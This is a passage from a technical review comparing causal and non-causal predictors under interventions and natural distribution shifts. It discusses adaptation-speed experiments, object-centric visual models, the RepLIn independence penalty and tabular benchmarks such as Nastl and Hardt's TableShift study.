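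An intervention on the effect can reverse the ranking. Suppose that, instead of the climate becoming wetter, someone operates a sluice so that the river is high on 90% of days whatever the weather. The causal model has to change two numbers, the probabilities of a high river on rainy and on dry days. The reverse model has to change all three of its numbers, but the squared distance between its old and new values is smaller in this example.

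| Intervention | Causal model | Reverse model |
|---|---|---|
| rain on 90% of days | 2.41 | 5.37 |
| river set high on 90% of days | 6.75 | 4.34 |

Both models have to unlearn the link between rain and river, which takes the same amount of adjustment in each here. The causal model also has to store the new 90% twice, once for rainy days and once for dry ones, while the reverse model stores it once. In general, the causal model is closer only if the new distribution of the effect falls within a certain radius of a point that depends on the old mechanisms. If the effect was already independent of the cause before the intervention, the radius is zero and the causal model's δ is K times the reverse model's.

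A softer intervention, which changes the distribution of the effect for only one value of the cause, fits the counting argument even less well. The causal model then has about K parameters to change and the reverse model about K², but their parameters have to move similar distances, and the causal model had no significant advantage in simulations.

Le Priol and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 values per variable and 100 random systems, tuning the learning rate separately for each model. They first sampled the mechanisms the same way Bengio and colleagues had. The causal model adapted faster after interventions on the cause, and the reverse model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it was also faster on average across five interventions of each kind.

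However, this way of drawing mechanisms makes the effect's values more evenly distributed than the cause's. With ten values per variable, this difference alone identifies the causal direction with an error rate of about 0.001, without any intervention. When the researchers drew the mechanisms differently to remove this clue, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause and none after interventions on the effect. Errors were also about ten times larger after interventions on the effect than after interventions on the cause, so the average over both kinds no longer favoured either model. For pairs of ten-dimensional Gaussian variables, the causal model adapted slightly faster after interventions on the cause, and the two models adapted equally fast after interventions on the effect.

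These results do not undermine the case for causal predictors before any fine-tuning. The error is measured over both variables together, and after an intervention on the effect, all of the causal model's error comes from predicting that effect. A causal model used only to predict rain has nothing to relearn, however slowly its other factor adapts.

The direction a model assumes can also have no effect on how fast it adapts. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a third variable, a sensitive attribute such as a person's sex. If only the distribution of this attribute changes, both models have to update the same factor by the same amount, so they adapt equally fast.

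### Fine-tuning the six models

Scherrer and colleagues extended the question to systems of 10 and 20 variables, with the same six models as in their zero-shot tests. They trained each model on 1,000 samples, enough for the average scores to be close, and then fine-tuned it on between one and about a hundred samples from a new intervention. They compared three ways of doing this:

- **Unconstrained adaptation** updates the networks for all variables.
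- **Sparse adaptation** updates only the network for the variable set by the intervention, which the researchers either supply or estimate.
- **Regularised adaptation** updates every network, but by different amounts. The weight for variable i is proportional to exp(sᵢ/t), where sᵢ is its NLL on the new samples and t is a temperature.

The regularised version is close to unconstrained adaptation at a high temperature t and close to sparse adaptation at a low one. If the NLL is 3.0 for one of 20 variables and 0.7 for the rest, the poorly predicted variable gets 34% of the total weight at t = 1 and 84% at t = 0.5. A weakness of the rule is that it also gives a high weight to a variable that was always hard to predict, even if its mechanism has not changed.

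The structured models adapted considerably faster than the monolithic ones at every graph density, but the causal models were only slightly faster than the other structured models. With few samples, the monolithic models overfitted after a single gradient step, and after three steps they overfitted on every score except the one for the intervened variable. The structured models overfitted much less, and the causal ones least, especially when predicting the parents of the intervened variable on sparse graphs.

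#### Where the updates fall

The researchers also measured the size of the gradient in each network. In the causal models, updates were small and mostly confined to the intervened variable. In the monolithic models, fine-tuning on 1 to 10 samples also produced large updates in most of the other networks. With enough training and fine-tuning data, unconstrained adaptation changed a causal model almost exactly as sparse adaptation did, as expected from the zero-gradient argument.

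Most of those networks had little to relearn, so this is weaker evidence for the adaptation-speed hypothesis than it appears. After a hard intervention, the ideal monolithic prediction changes only for the intervened variable and its parents. In a sparse graph with one arrow per variable, an average of two networks out of twenty therefore need to change, compared with one in the causal model. A perfectly trained monolithic model would have an expected gradient of zero on the other eighteen. The large updates must therefore come mainly from noise in the few new samples and from weights that training had estimated badly. The updates shrank considerably with 100 samples, which fits this explanation.

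EXP-AntiCausal, which predicts each variable from its effects, had updates about as small and local as those of EXP-Causal, and smaller than those of EXP-Skeleton, which uses both causes and effects. If small updates were a sign of correct causal direction, EXP-AntiCausal should have had large ones, because an intervention can change the relation between a variable and its effects in many parts of the graph. But EXP-AntiCausal and EXP-Causal both use half as many inputs as EXP-Skeleton. Most of the benefit in fine-tuning therefore again appears to come from restricting the inputs, with causal direction adding a little.

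The monolithic models may have overfitted partly because the step size, 0.1 for every model, was too large for them. For a given error signal, a single example produces a first-layer gradient about √19 ≈ 4.4 times as large in a network with 19 inputs as in a network with one. The step size is probably not the whole explanation, since MAML also overfitted, even though it was trained to perform well after one gradient step of this size.

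Regularised adaptation worked nearly as well as sparse adaptation, even though only the sparse version was given information about which variable had been set. In systems of 10 variables, ten steps of unconstrained adaptation on a few samples made the causal model overfit, while the other two methods kept improving it. These tests used only EXP-Causal, so they don't show how much a monolithic model would gain from similar constraints.

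### Sparse updates and reusable mechanisms

Later methods often restrict adaptation to one part of the model. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) describes a video model that adapts to an unknown intervention by training only one component, the "intervention slot", for a few hundred steps. This assumes that the change is local, so a good result would show that local updates are sufficient, but not that a causal model's updates would stay local without the restriction.

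Sparse updates are also possible for non-causal predictors. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) shows that in linear systems, an intervention that changes the causal connections of only a few inputs changes only a few regression coefficients. Fine-tuning can then estimate a sparse correction to an ordinary regression.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, study how a model could need even fewer new examples when a mechanism learned in one part of a system reappears in another. In their simplest example, which uses arithmetic modulo 10, the target is X₁ − X₂ plus noise in the training data and X₃ − X₂ plus the same kind of noise in the new data. No set of inputs has the same relation to the target in both, so a search for invariant inputs would find nothing to transfer. But the subtraction is unchanged, and someone who knows the target's new causal parents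 can reuse it without any new examples.

Without that knowledge, their method builds a predictor for every possible arrangement of parents and shared mechanisms and picks the one that does best on held-out examples from the new system. The simplest example has at most 98 candidates. For a chain of T variables, the search adds an error of order √(T³ log T / n) with n new examples, so adaptation is fast only if T is small compared with the cube root of n. The square root comes from selecting a single predictor. Kostin and colleagues improve on this simple selection rule for linear regression.

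In simulations with ten variables, the search needed about 5 new examples to match a model given the true structure. With six variables and no observed steps between the inputs and the target, it needed about 15. When the new target used multiplication, which was absent from the training data, the search did only as well as training on the new examples alone.

A harder test used Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. The training data contained the operations it uses, such as taking a maximum or a remainder, but not the algorithm itself. The search performed as well as the model with the true structure after about 20 examples. A model trained only on the new examples was still 0.13 worse in NLL after 1,000.

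The search is practical only for short chains, because the number of candidates grows very quickly with chain length. A version that uses gradient descent instead did about as well as training from scratch when there were very few new examples. After 1,000 examples, it had closed roughly half the gap to the full search. The baselines either ignored the old data or pooled it with the new data. None was a large monolithic network trained on the old data and then fine-tuned on the new, which is the alternative most practitioners would try.

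## When the causal variables must be inferred from images or text

In the experiments so far, every variable had its own column in the data. A camera pointed at the river would instead record the rain, the water level and the gauge together as a grid of pixels. A model has to infer these variables from the pixels before a causal graph can help.

### From pixels to variables

Researchers usually write the problem as x = g(z), where z is the causal variables, x is the image and g is the unknown process that produces x from z. A model has to learn to reverse g. Liu, Alahi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Triplet*, call this problem ill-posed without labels, because ordinary observational data are of limited help and the right level of description is ambiguous. For example, a river scene could have one variable for the water level or one for every wave.

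When the gauge has its own column, a mask can remove it from the inputs used to predict the river level. This simple remedy is not available for a photograph, because someone first has to identify which pixels show the gauge. A feature that should measure only the river level may also contain information about the gauge, in which case a correct graph gives no protection when somebody tampers with the gauge.

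Checking whether a model has found the right variables is also hard, because it requires knowing the true ones. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of realistic simulated scenes in which the true variables are known. One common score, the mean correlation coefficient, measures how closely the learned features track the true variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses it on videos from this benchmark with 57 hidden variables. However, a high score does not guarantee good predictions after an intervention.

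### Blocks that push and colours that react

In 2021, Ke and colleagues built two simulated visual environments in which every action is an intervention, and used them to test predictions directly.

The Physics world contains three or five blocks of different weights. Heavier blocks can push lighter ones, so the graph has an arrow from each block to every lighter one. An intervention moves one block. In the simplest version, darker blocks are heavier. In another, each weight has its own colour and shape, and the model has to learn which blocks are heavier by observing which push which.

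The Chemistry world has five objects in fixed positions, each with one of five colours. For each object, a small random network computes the colour probabilities from the colours of its parents in a causal graph. An intervention sets one object's colour regardless of its parents, and the simulator then redraws the colours of all its descendants. The researchers can choose the graph, and they used a chain, a full graph with an arrow between every pair of objects, and a collider, where changing one object affects at most one other.

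Every model has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a transition model, which predicts the features after an action. The models differ in how they divide up the scene:

- **Autoencoders**, the monolithic models, store the whole scene in a single vector.
- **Modular models** have a separate vector, or slot, for each object and a separate transition network for each slot.
- **Graph networks** also have a slot for each object, but they combine the slots only in pairs.

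Ke and colleagues trained the models either to reconstruct the images or to predict features close to those of the true next image and far from those of other images (contrastive training). For contrastively trained models predicting ten actions ahead, the table shows how often the prediction was closer to the true outcome than to any other image in a large collection. The last two rows are zero-shot tests with shades absent from training.

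| Physics test | Autoencoder | Graph network | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | 34.4% | 72.1% | 90.6% |
| 5 blocks | 44.7% | 50.1% | 52.4% |
| 3 blocks, new shades | 18.9% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| 5 blocks, new shades | 34.6% | 55.3% | 55.6% |

The structured models did better in every row. Ke and colleagues also conclude that these models scale better to larger graphs, but this table does not support that. The modular model's lead over the autoencoder fell from 56 points with three blocks to 8 with five. With reconstruction training, before the final joint fine-tuning, the modular model instead went from 4 points behind with three blocks to 8 points ahead with five. Some scores also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points for the autoencoder on five blocks.

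The new shades are the only real distribution shift here, because the other tests use the same kinds of intervention as the training data. With three blocks, each model lost between 38% and 49% of its score. With five, the structured models lost nothing and the autoencoder lost 10 points, well within its variation between runs. The structured models still scored higher after the shift, but there is little evidence that the shift harmed them less.

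#### Using the predictions to reach a goal

The researchers also used the models to choose actions that would bring the scene to a target arrangement. With three blocks and a target ten actions away, the modular model succeeded only 7% of the time, despite its score of 90.6% in the table. The autoencoder succeeded 2% of the time, and the graph network averaged 66%, with very large variation. With five blocks, no model exceeded 1%. Structure helped most when each of five blocks had its own colour and shape. In that setting, the graph network reached 68% of targets, the modular model 63% and the autoencoder 3%.

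The next table gives success rates in the Chemistry world for targets ten actions away, after reconstruction training. The last column gives the rate for repeating the actions that originally produced the target, which often fails because the colours are partly random.

| Graph | Autoencoder | Graph network | Modular | Repeating the original actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23% | 10% | 24% | 38% |
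| Full | 24% | 2% | 29% | 24% |
| Collider | 48% | 35% | 70% | 80% |

In this test, the modular model beat the autoencoder by 22 points on the collider, where effects travel only one step, but by 1 point on the chain. This contrasts with Ke and colleagues' report that structured models do better with long chains of cause and effect. The graph network did worse than the autoencoder on all three graphs, so having slots was not enough by itself to beat the autoencoder.

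### Slots without arrows

The modular models' gain more likely comes from giving each object its own slot and its own network than from learning a causal graph. Ke and colleagues describe the models as having directed edges, but each object's transition network receives the slots of all the objects, and nothing in the training removes any of these inputs. The models are therefore monolithic in the sense that Scherrer and colleagues use, and they resemble that paper's Pseudo-LL model more than its causal ones.

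A model can even score well on ranking without learning any causal arrows. In an early version of Chemistry, the objects started each episode in random positions. A model that encoded only shapes and positions could pick out the right image, since hardly any other image in the collection had the same arrangement. When the researchers held the starting positions fixed, the scores dropped sharply.

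The task also avoids the main danger for monolithic predictors, which is relying on an effect to infer its cause, as a model does when it predicts the river level from the gauge. The models here predict the next state from the current state and the action, so they never see a later effect of what they are predicting. These experiments are therefore evidence for dividing a scene into objects, but they hardly test whether using causal inputs protects a model when interventions shift the data.

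#### Whether modules find their own roles

The modular model had one slot per object because the researchers had specified the number of objects. Mittal and colleagues examined how well modules divide up a task by themselves. In their simplest task, each example has two numbers and a label that determines which weighted sum of the numbers is the right answer. They varied the number of rules from 2 to 32, gave each network as many modules as there were rules, and trained about 20,000 models.

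The modules often collapsed, meaning one was never active while another handled two rules. This got worse as the number of rules grew. Making the choice of module depend only on the label helped but did not solve the problem. More data would not have solved it either, because training used new examples at every step. With only a few rules, a single large network sometimes did better than the modular ones.

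These tests did not involve interventions. The shifted data had more widely spread numbers or sequences of a different length.

### Recognising actions on unfamiliar objects

*Causal Triplet* tests the same problem in more realistic scenes. A model receives two images, from before and after an action, and has to identify the action, such as opening or cleaning. The data include 100,000 image pairs from simulated rooms, with 7 actions and 24 types of object, and 2,632 pairs from videos of real kitchens. In the training data, certain actions are correlated with certain objects. The test data contain either new combinations of familiar objects and actions or new objects.

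In simulated images of a single object, a standard image network (ResNet) named the action correctly 96% of the time on familiar combinations of object and action, but only 36% of the time on new ones. Liu and colleagues predicted the type of object from the network's action features with 87% accuracy, so those features also encoded the object. Penalising this object information raised accuracy on new combinations to 41%. Penalising changes in features that the action should not affect raised it to 47%, but this required labels for what each action affects. Accuracy varied by 13 to 18 points between runs, so neither gain is reliable.

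In rooms with many objects, giving a network the true outline of the object that had changed raised accuracy on new objects from 30% to 42%. A network that had to find the objects itself, using a method called Slot Attention, reached only 21%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Slot Attention, because the researchers froze its encoder but continued to train the ordinary network. Even so, its reconstructed images were blurry and it often divided the scene badly.

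#### Subtracting the two images

Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, had much better results on this benchmark without recovering the scene's variables. Their model represents an action by the difference between the features of the two images:

δ = φ(image after) − φ(image before)

Subtraction removes everything that stayed the same. Training encourages the difference, δ, to have few non-zero entries and to be similar when the same action is applied to different objects. In scenes with many objects, the model computes a difference for each small patch of the image and uses the patches that changed most.

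For single objects, accuracy rose to 91–95% on new combinations and 71–75% on new objects. The next table compares the models in rooms with many objects.

| Model | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 83% | 30% |
| ResNet with the true outline | 90% | 42% |
| Slot Attention, best version | 66% | 21% |
| Difference vectors, best version | 94% | 48% |

Difference vectors even outperformed the network with the true outline. Some of this advantage may come from a stronger pretrained image network, since accuracy on new objects ranged from 30% to 48% depending on which pretrained network the researchers used.

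The single-object tests vary the method's components while keeping the image network the same. An ordinary classifier reached 47% on new objects, and using the difference vector with no other change raised this to 67%. Adding both penalties raised it to 75%, and removing only the penalty that encourages sparse changes lowered that by 2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing the same scene before and after an action, and little came from explicitly enforcing the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

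Accuracy on the real kitchen data remains low. On new objects, the best model in *Causal Triplet* was right 27% of the time and the best difference model 34%. Even on familiar objects, the difference model reached only 59%. Alimisis and Diou acknowledge that this is too low for practical use. They also note that a single vector per action cannot represent how an action's appearance changes with context.

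### Learning the graph once the variables have labels

Some researchers make the problem easier by labelling the variables. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) train an encoder on images labelled with the value of every variable, such as the tilt of each domino, but their method still has to learn the causal graph.

Even with labels, the features may have the wrong scale. If the encoder reads a tilt of 20° as 17°, a model that combines its readings with commands in true degrees will make errors even if its causal graph is right. The method therefore sets variables to known values, compares these with the encoder's readings and fits a correction for each variable. It then freezes these corrections and uses further interventions to find the directions of the graph's arrows.

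In a controlled domino task, 1,800 interventional records were enough to recover the true graph. The same number of additional observational records left the direction of six arrows undetermined, as we would expect if several graphs imply the same independencies. Choosing each intervention to resolve the most uncertain arrows took as many records as intervening on the variables in a fixed order.

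Among the other tasks, the learned graphs were correct for a physical simulation of falling dominoes and for a pick-and-place task. For a system of gears with six variables, and so only 15 pairs, the learned graph differed from the true one by seven arrows. Graph learning can therefore fail even after labels have solved much of the problem of finding the variables.

### Removing an effect from the features

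In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) supply both the labels and the relevant causal relations. They ask whether a network can use this knowledge to avoid relying on an effect whose value was set by an intervention.

Their simplest data set, Windmill, consists of points in a plane. A cause A, which is 1 for 60% of points, determines which blade a point lies on. Its effect B determines the point's distance from the centre. In ordinary data B always equals A, while an intervention sets B by coin flip. A point's position always determines A, but the blades are curved, so distance is much easier to learn.

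The researchers trained a network on 39,600 observational and 400 interventional samples. It predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on observational data, but only 58.56% when an intervention set B, slightly worse than always guessing 1. Giving the interventional samples as much weight as the observational ones, which the researchers call resampling, lowered the observational accuracy to 93.24% and raised the interventional accuracy to 68.65%. Accuracy on B stayed near 100% throughout. This is the gauge problem again, except that the misleading effect and the useful information are now in the same input.

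#### Measuring what the features share

The network computes separate features F_A and F_B for predicting the two variables. After an intervention on B, the variables are independent, so features that each described only their own variable would be independent too. Sreekumar and Boddeti measure dependence with the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (NHSIC). For N samples, let K and L be tables of how similar each pair of samples is in F_A and in F_B. Then

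HSIC(F_A, F_B) = trace(KHLH) / (N − 1)²

where H is a matrix that subtracts averages. The score is high if samples with similar F_A also tend to have similar F_B. Dividing by √(HSIC(F_A, F_A) × HSIC(F_B, F_B)) gives the NHSIC, which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for independent ones. On interventional data, it was 0.786 for the ordinary network and 0.537 for the resampled one.

Sreekumar and Boddeti then trained many networks of different sizes for different lengths of time. The rank correlation between NHSIC and the relative drop in accuracy was 0.81. Every network with a large drop had strongly dependent features, but some networks with dependent features had no large drop. This may be because NHSIC is symmetric, so it also rises when F_B contains information about A, which does not make predictions of A less accurate.

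#### The penalty and its guarantee

The RepLIn method adds two terms to the usual prediction error. The first is the NHSIC between F_A and F_B, computed only on interventional samples because A and B are independent only there. The second favours features that depend on their own labels, since the network could otherwise minimise the first with features that contain no useful information.

A linear example shows why adding interventional data is not enough. Suppose A has variance 1 and B equals A. The input consists of one noisy reading of each, with noise of variance 1. If an intervention replaces B with an independent variable of variance 1, and a share β of the training samples comes from such interventions, least squares gives the reading of B a weight of

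(1 − β) / (4 − (1 − β)²)

when predicting A. This reaches zero only if all the data are interventional. After an intervention, the mean squared error is 0.77 for β = 0.01 and 0.54 for β = 0.5, compared with 0.50 for a predictor that ignores B's reading.

Forcing the features to be independent leaves two useful solutions in the linear case. Either each variable's features use its own reading, which is the robust solution, or the two are swapped. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that the robust solution has the lower training error if the interventional share satisfies both

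β ≥ 1 − 1/|w| and β ≥ min(v_A/(2v_B + v_A), v_U/(w²v_A))

w is the strength of A's effect on B, v_A is the variance of A, v_B is the variance of B under intervention, and v_U is the noise in A's reading. Apart from this noise, the reading records A at its true scale. In the example, the condition requires a third of the data to be interventional, or half if w doubles. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller share may work in practice.

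#### Results on Windmill, faces and comments

The table shows accuracy on A in Windmill after interventions on B. The fourth column gives the best result among six methods that are designed to be robust across environments but don't use the independence of A and B.

| Interventional share | Ordinary training | Resampling | Best other method | RepLIn | RepLIn with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
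| 50% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 80.1% | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 62.8% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 59.5% | 71.0% | 79.9% | 73.6% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 60.2% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 67.5% | 78.4% |

RepLIn with resampling beats every alternative at every share of interventional data. Sreekumar and Boddeti make this claim for RepLIn in general, but without resampling it falls behind other methods when 5% or less of the data are interventional.

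The first row bears on a comparison missing from Scherrer and colleagues' simulations, which had no plain monolithic predictor trained on observational and interventional data together. Here, an ordinary network with half of its data from interventions was still 11 points less accurate than RepLIn, which also used the independence that interventions create. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the ordinary networks had to compress their features into a single number, while RepLIn could use two.

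For photographs of faces, the researchers treated smiling as a cause of gender. They created this relation by selecting photographs, and simulated interventions by selecting ones in which the two were unrelated. RepLIn's relative drop in accuracy on smiling was 4 to 7 points smaller than with resampling alone. In sample images, the ordinary network relied on regions such as hair and hats, while RepLIn relied on the mouth. However, the researchers picked these images from cases that only RepLIn had classified correctly.

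They used the same approach for online comments, where a label for mentions of women always matched the label for toxicity in the observational data. RepLIn again had a smaller drop than resampling, although the penalty became less effective at making the features independent as the interventional share approached 1%. Both experiments reproduced the statistical effect of an intervention by selecting existing faces and comments, not by altering them.

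Using RepLIn requires knowing which samples are interventional, which variable the intervention set, and what that variable's parents are. An error in any of these could make RepLIn enforce the wrong independence or miss the right one. It also needs labels for the variables, so it does not discover them.

RepLIn needed much more interventional data in a larger system. This system had two causes and three effects, and each effect was a logical combination of other variables. When half of the training data were interventional, RepLIn raised accuracy on the causes by 7 to 16 points. At 30% the gain was between 1 and 3 points, and at 10% or less RepLIn was on average slightly worse than resampling alone. The input in this test kept the signals from the five variables in separate positions, which made them easier to separate than in a photograph.

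## Real tabular data with natural shifts

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which variable had changed between training and test because they had changed it themselves or selected data to imitate a change. Deployed models also face shifts that nobody designed, such as a new region or a different group of patients. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested 16 such shifts and found none where causal predictors beat a model that uses every available feature.

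### Sorting features without a known graph

Each task is a yes/no prediction about health, employment, education, social benefits or politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shifts in tabular data. The people or institutions in each data set fall into groups called domains, and the researchers trained models on some domains and tested them on others. The table shows six of the tasks. In it, the "arguably causal" features include the causal features.

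| Task | Training domains | Test domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | other US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | other education levels | no high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Diabetes | white | other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | underweight or normal weight | overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
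| Death in hospital | other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |
| Household income at least 3 times the poverty line | US citizens | non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |

Nobody knows the causal graph for any of these tasks, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a doctor. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. The arguably causal list also includes features whose effect is plausible but uncertain, and features that may be both cause and effect.

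For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and whether the person has smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Income, weight, diet, alcohol and exercise are only arguably causal, because they affect the risk of diabetes but a diagnosis also changes how people live. The anti-causal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, strokes and heart disease, which diabetes makes more likely.

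These lists do not closely match the causal parents that the theory requires. Age is a major risk factor for diabetes, but it is not among the 25 features. For death in hospital, the five causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, so a model limited to them has no blood pressure reading or any other sign of how ill an intensive care patient is. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the strict list may leave out real causes, so they added the broader one. But the broader list sometimes contains nearly every feature, such as 39 of the 40 for predicting sepsis, and comparing it with the full set then reveals little.

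For each list, the researchers trained gradient-boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed to be robust to shifts. They used 12 methods on tasks with one training domain and 23 on tasks with several. They tried 50 settings of each method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, without using the test domain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

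Many of the tasks had plenty of data. The diabetes task, for example, has 1.4 million people and 25 features, so it could hardly show the benefit of restricting a model's inputs when data are scarce.

### Accuracy with causes only and with everything

In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training and test domains, and models with the arguably causal features did better than those with only the causal ones, though both results hold only "up to error bars". Neither causal list was ever significantly better than using all features, but in some tasks the advantage of using all features was not significant. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer.

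The differences in accuracy varied a lot between tasks. For income, accuracy in New England ranged from roughly 60% to 80%, including a constant predictor that always gives the more common answer. For diabetes, all test-domain accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other, at around 83%. For unemployment, they were all between about 95% and 96%.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used the same feature lists on eight of the TableShift tasks and reported averages. Each table cell gives the accuracy in the training domains, then in the test domain. Group DRO minimises the error of the worst-off group.

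| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 81.2% / 69.9% | 84.8% / 76.7% | 85.2% / 77.0% |
| Plain neural network | 80.5% / 69.7% | 81.9% / 73.8% | 83.6% / 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9% / 69.6% | 83.8% / 73.5% | 78.4% / 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.9% / 61.2% | 68.2% / 63.0% | 71.2% / 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 54.4% / 56.6% | 62.3% / 63.5% | 59.7% / 63.1% |

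The strict causal list did worst in the test domain with every method. The broader causal list performed more like the full feature set. With the plain neural network, it was 1.7 points behind the full set in the training domains but 0.5 points ahead in the test domain, as causal theory predicts. The difference is small, though, and these figures are averages over five randomly chosen settings, not results from tuned models. Boosted trees were the best method overall, and with them the full set did slightly better in both the training and test domains.

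#### The drop between domains

A causal model might be less accurate overall but lose less accuracy when the domain changes. Nastl and Hardt therefore also measured the shift gap, the difference between a model's accuracy in the training and test domains. In seven tasks, models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than models with causal features. Models with causal features lost less only in the task of predicting death in hospital, where the models predicted that everyone would survive. In 15 tasks, the shift gaps of models with all features and models with arguably causal features were indistinguishable.

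Part of the gap would arise regardless of what a model has learned. Diabetes is more common in the test domain than in the training domain, so a predictor that always predicts "no diabetes" loses 4.7 points. The trained models lost between about 4.2 and 5.0 points, so nearly all of their drop could come from this change in how common the disease is. Four weak features give a model little information about the higher rate of diabetes in the new group, whereas blood pressure and cholesterol may provide some.

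#### Adding effects of the target

Five tasks have features that Nastl and Hardt regard as anti-causal. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the test domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved test-domain accuracy in all five tasks.

The unemployment task suggests why. Its anti-causal features are the number of weeks worked in the past year, the usual hours worked per week and whether the person worked last week. These follow from being unemployed almost by definition, at every level of education, so they should still predict unemployment when education levels shift.

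The other 11 tasks have no features labelled anti-causal. Most of this benchmark therefore contains few or no effects of the target that could mislead a monolithic predictor, and none of its domains comes from an intervention on such an effect.

### Methods that look for invariance or causes

Nastl and Hardt also tested methods designed to find stable relationships automatically. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in error between training domains. Eight tasks had enough training domains to test these two methods and three related methods.

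None of the five methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. IRM was indistinguishable in accuracy from a model trained on one of the causal lists in three tasks, and REx was in four. Nastl and Hardt point out that these matches could mean the methods had found causal features, or only that all of these models predicted poorly. They also cite earlier comparisons on image and tabular data, in which no method of this type systematically beat ordinary training. Kostin and colleagues attribute this record to two problems. The training domains usually don't contain enough information to identify the invariant features, and those features may predict poorly in a particular target domain.

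Algorithms that search for causes did no better. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) returned causes in only one of the six tasks it could run on. An empty answer from ICP can mean that no set of features had a constant relation to the target across the training domains, or that several sets did but had no feature in common. The PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from conditional independencies, returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks. FCI, a version of PC that allows for hidden variables, did so in one.

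Some of the algorithms' answers were clearly wrong. For diabetes, PC and FCI both returned high blood pressure as the only cause, although Nastl and Hardt classify it as an effect. Another algorithm, run on 1,000 people because of its memory requirements, returned being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. The data were difficult for these methods because yes/no answers, categories and continuous numbers were mixed together, and the researchers had to divide the continuous variables into five bins for PC and FCI. A practitioner with a similar data set would have the same difficulty.

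### Checks on the labels and the strength of the shift

The researchers surely made some mistakes in sorting the features by hand, so they tested how much their results depended on it. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal list, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. They trained more than 450,000 further models for these and other checks. Almost no subset beat using all features. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 500 subsets are a tiny sample of the 8 million possible for the income task alone, and a random subset is unlikely to be the best stable one.

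The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Models were more accurate in new schools when their inputs left out the skill that the question tested, even though that skill affects whether a pupil answers correctly. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this, but they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the test schools. The training data may have contained too few examples of some skills for the models to learn how hard they are. This would be an instance of the problem that Christiansen and colleagues raised about inputs outside the training range.

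The researchers also ran a simulation to find out when causal features would predict better. They generated a target with causes, effects and confounders, using either linear equations or random neural networks, and trained on 1,000 samples. Then they added shifts of 0 to 10 to the target, the features or the confounders. Using all features gave the best accuracy except when only the effects of the target shifted. In that case, the causal features did better once the shift was strong.

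This agrees with the river chain, where the monolithic rule tolerated a moderate drift of the gauge. But it did not tolerate somebody setting the gauge by hand, and the simulation included only additive shifts. The need for a strong shift therefore applies to additive shifts and does not carry over to interventions in general.

### Whether the premises held

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the benchmark does not contradict causal theory, because its causal features do not behave as causes should. They start from measurements in Nastl and Hardt's appendix of how much each feature's relation to the target changes between domains. They examine income, voting and public health insurance, three tasks in which using all features had an especially large advantage.

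Many of the features with the largest changes were labelled causal or arguably causal. These included race and place of birth for income, and age and difficulties with vision for public health insurance. Many non-causal features changed little or not at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels are wrong or that unmeasured variables affect both the features and the target. Either way, it is unsurprising that a model with access to the stable non-causal features did better.

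The measurements support this less firmly than the reply suggests, because they were made one feature at a time, while invariance concerns the relation between the target and all its parents together. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ plus noise in two domains. In the first, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Y rises by 1 on average for each unit of X₁. In the second, X₂ tends to rise by 0.5 for each unit of X₁, so Y rises by 1.5. The relation between Y and X₁ differs between the domains, although both features are causes of Y and its mechanism is the same. The measure is also hard to interpret, because its values for whole tasks range from 0.01 for lead levels in children to 47 billion for length of stay in intensive care.

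The argument about missing causes is stronger, and the way the benchmark defines its domains supports it. In the hypertension task, the models train on people of normal weight or less and are tested on people who are overweight or obese. Weight affects blood pressure but is not among the 18 features, so the shift acts on an unmeasured cause, and the minimax theorem does not cover such shifts. The same problem is likely wherever the variable that separates the domains also affects the target, as education affects unemployment.

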